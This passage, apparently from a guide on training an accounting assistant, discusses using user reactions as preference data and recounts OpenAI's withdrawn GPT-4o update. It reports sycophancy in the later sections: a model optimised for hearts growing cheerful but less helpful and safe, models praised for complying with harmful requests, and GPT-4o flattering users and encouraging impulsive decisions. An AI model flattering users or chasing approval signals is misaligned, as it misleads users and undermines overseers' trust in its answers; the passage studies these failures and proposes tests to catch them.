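The comparison model must stay the same, and both models should answer the same new questions. Even then, a change that harms both models equally won't show up in the win rate. If the VAT rate changes and both models still give the old rate, the win rate may stay the same while every answer is wrong. The company also needs accuracy tests with current answers.

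Four events should prompt the company to collect new labels:

- The win rate or accuracy for one task type falls, and a second sample confirms it.
- A new feature or a new group of customers brings questions that the test set doesn't contain.
- Bookkeepers start to disagree with the automatic judge more often than before.
- A tax rule or company policy changes which answer is correct.

Before ordering thousands of labels, the company can repeat the relabelling check described earlier with current customers. If preferences have shifted, the company needs to replace the old labels. If they haven't but the assistant does badly on new questions, it needs preference pairs for those questions. The company should also rerun the test set whenever it changes the system prompt or the retrieval software, even if the model is the same.

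### Who gives feedback

Customers' reactions, a possible source of free preference data, come from a small and unusual part of the traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues studied heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot and found that only about 0.1% of its messages received one. These came mostly in conversations about personal bonds with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

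Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. If 0.1% of messages receive a heart, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. At that rate, an accounting assistant that writes 10,000 messages a day would get about ten hearts a day, and probably few of them would be for a correct depreciation schedule.

When groups of users react at different rates, the group that receives fewer messages can supply most of the reactions. Suppose 80% of messages go to bookkeepers, who react to 1% of them, and 20% go to casual users, who react to 10%. Casual users then supply 71% of the reactions. Training on those reactions would bring back the group shift the company had tried to remove.

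People also give feedback in their next message, for example by rephrasing a question or pointing out a mistake. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations from two public collections and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the later user turns. This feedback was hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback.

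### What feedback rewards

A positive reaction may mean that an answer was correct, friendly or what the user wanted to hear. In the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, prompts whose answers received praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users had praised the model for complying with harmful requests.

Han and colleagues saw similar problems in a live test. They used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a model, with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on the predicted chance of a heart. The small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The model's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When they optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" At the usual rate, a 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, so it is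 weak evidence about how the other users felt.

The predicted hearts were still useful for testing. Across ten earlier models, each model's average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts after its release. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8. Han and colleagues had not trained those models to earn hearts, so the correlation might weaken once a model learns to exploit the score. They recommend using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

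Liu and colleagues tested whether negative feedback could improve a model. The table shows their results with Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and feedback from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder ones.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
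| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| SFT on its answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same prompts, with the complaint shown to GPT-4o-mini | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of complaints helped on short questions but made the model worse on hard ones than it was at the start. Praise and criticism alone had little effect. None of these runs used DPO, and most of the gain on hard questions came from having a stronger model write the answers.

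*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a more favourable result for DPO itself. Its system judges whether items in a social media feed suit a user. The developers repeatedly trained the model with DPO on explicit user feedback, and used language models to supply preferences where feedback was missing. Accuracy rose from 74.9% after SFT to 79.4% after DPO for feeds that matched the user's wishes, and from 99.2% to 99.4% for feeds that didn't. However, the task has a much clearer answer than most chat, and these test scores don't measure changes in user behaviour.

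Language models may not be able to fully replace users as a source of feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that user feedback contains information that the models miss. This is plausible for an accounting assistant, since the customer may be the only one who knows that an answer used the wrong ledger.

### How the model shapes its own feedback

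Users can react only to answers they see. If the assistant adds a cheerful tip to 99% of its answers, 1,000 of every 100,000 answers have no tip. If users react to 0.1% of answers, the company gets about one reaction to an answer without a tip, which is too few to learn whether customers prefer answers without tips. Customers who dislike the tips may also stop using the assistant, and their opinions disappear from the data. Training again on this feedback can make the tips even more common.

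To avoid this, the company could show users two different answers to a small random share of questions and ask which is better. Each choice gives a preference pair, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that the user disliked one answer.

Building a pair from a user's correction, with the first answer marked as rejected and the revised one as chosen, can mislead training because the model wrote the revised answer after reading an extra message. When Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare such answers, the revised one won 58% of the time if the prompt included the user's feedback, but only 25% of the time if it contained just the original question. If a customer asks for the VAT on an invoice and then asks for the journal entry too, training on that pair could teach the assistant to add journal entries that other customers don't want.

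Feedback is safer to use for choosing which questions to label. The company can take questions that led to complaints, add a random sample of others, generate two new answers to each and have bookkeepers choose the better one. Nie and colleagues also relied mainly on trained annotators, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and used those predictions only to help select training examples. They also filtered out pairs based on differences in length and emoji count, so that their reward model wouldn't learn those cues.

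### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure involving user feedback, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

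The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and says that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

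Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users in the live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. Thumbs-up reactions had influenced both the training and the live comparison, so the comparison was poorly suited to revealing answers that pleased users without helping them. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good.

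The account describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals and does not mention DPO, so it is evidence about the risks of user feedback, not about DPO's performance in a live service. DPO could still learn the same habit from the same user reactions if they made agreeable answers more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

The accounting company can test for this, for example by writing 100 questions in which a customer confidently proposes a wrong VAT treatment and counting how often each new version agrees. If the count rises, the company should hold back the release, even if many customers in the live comparison liked its answers.
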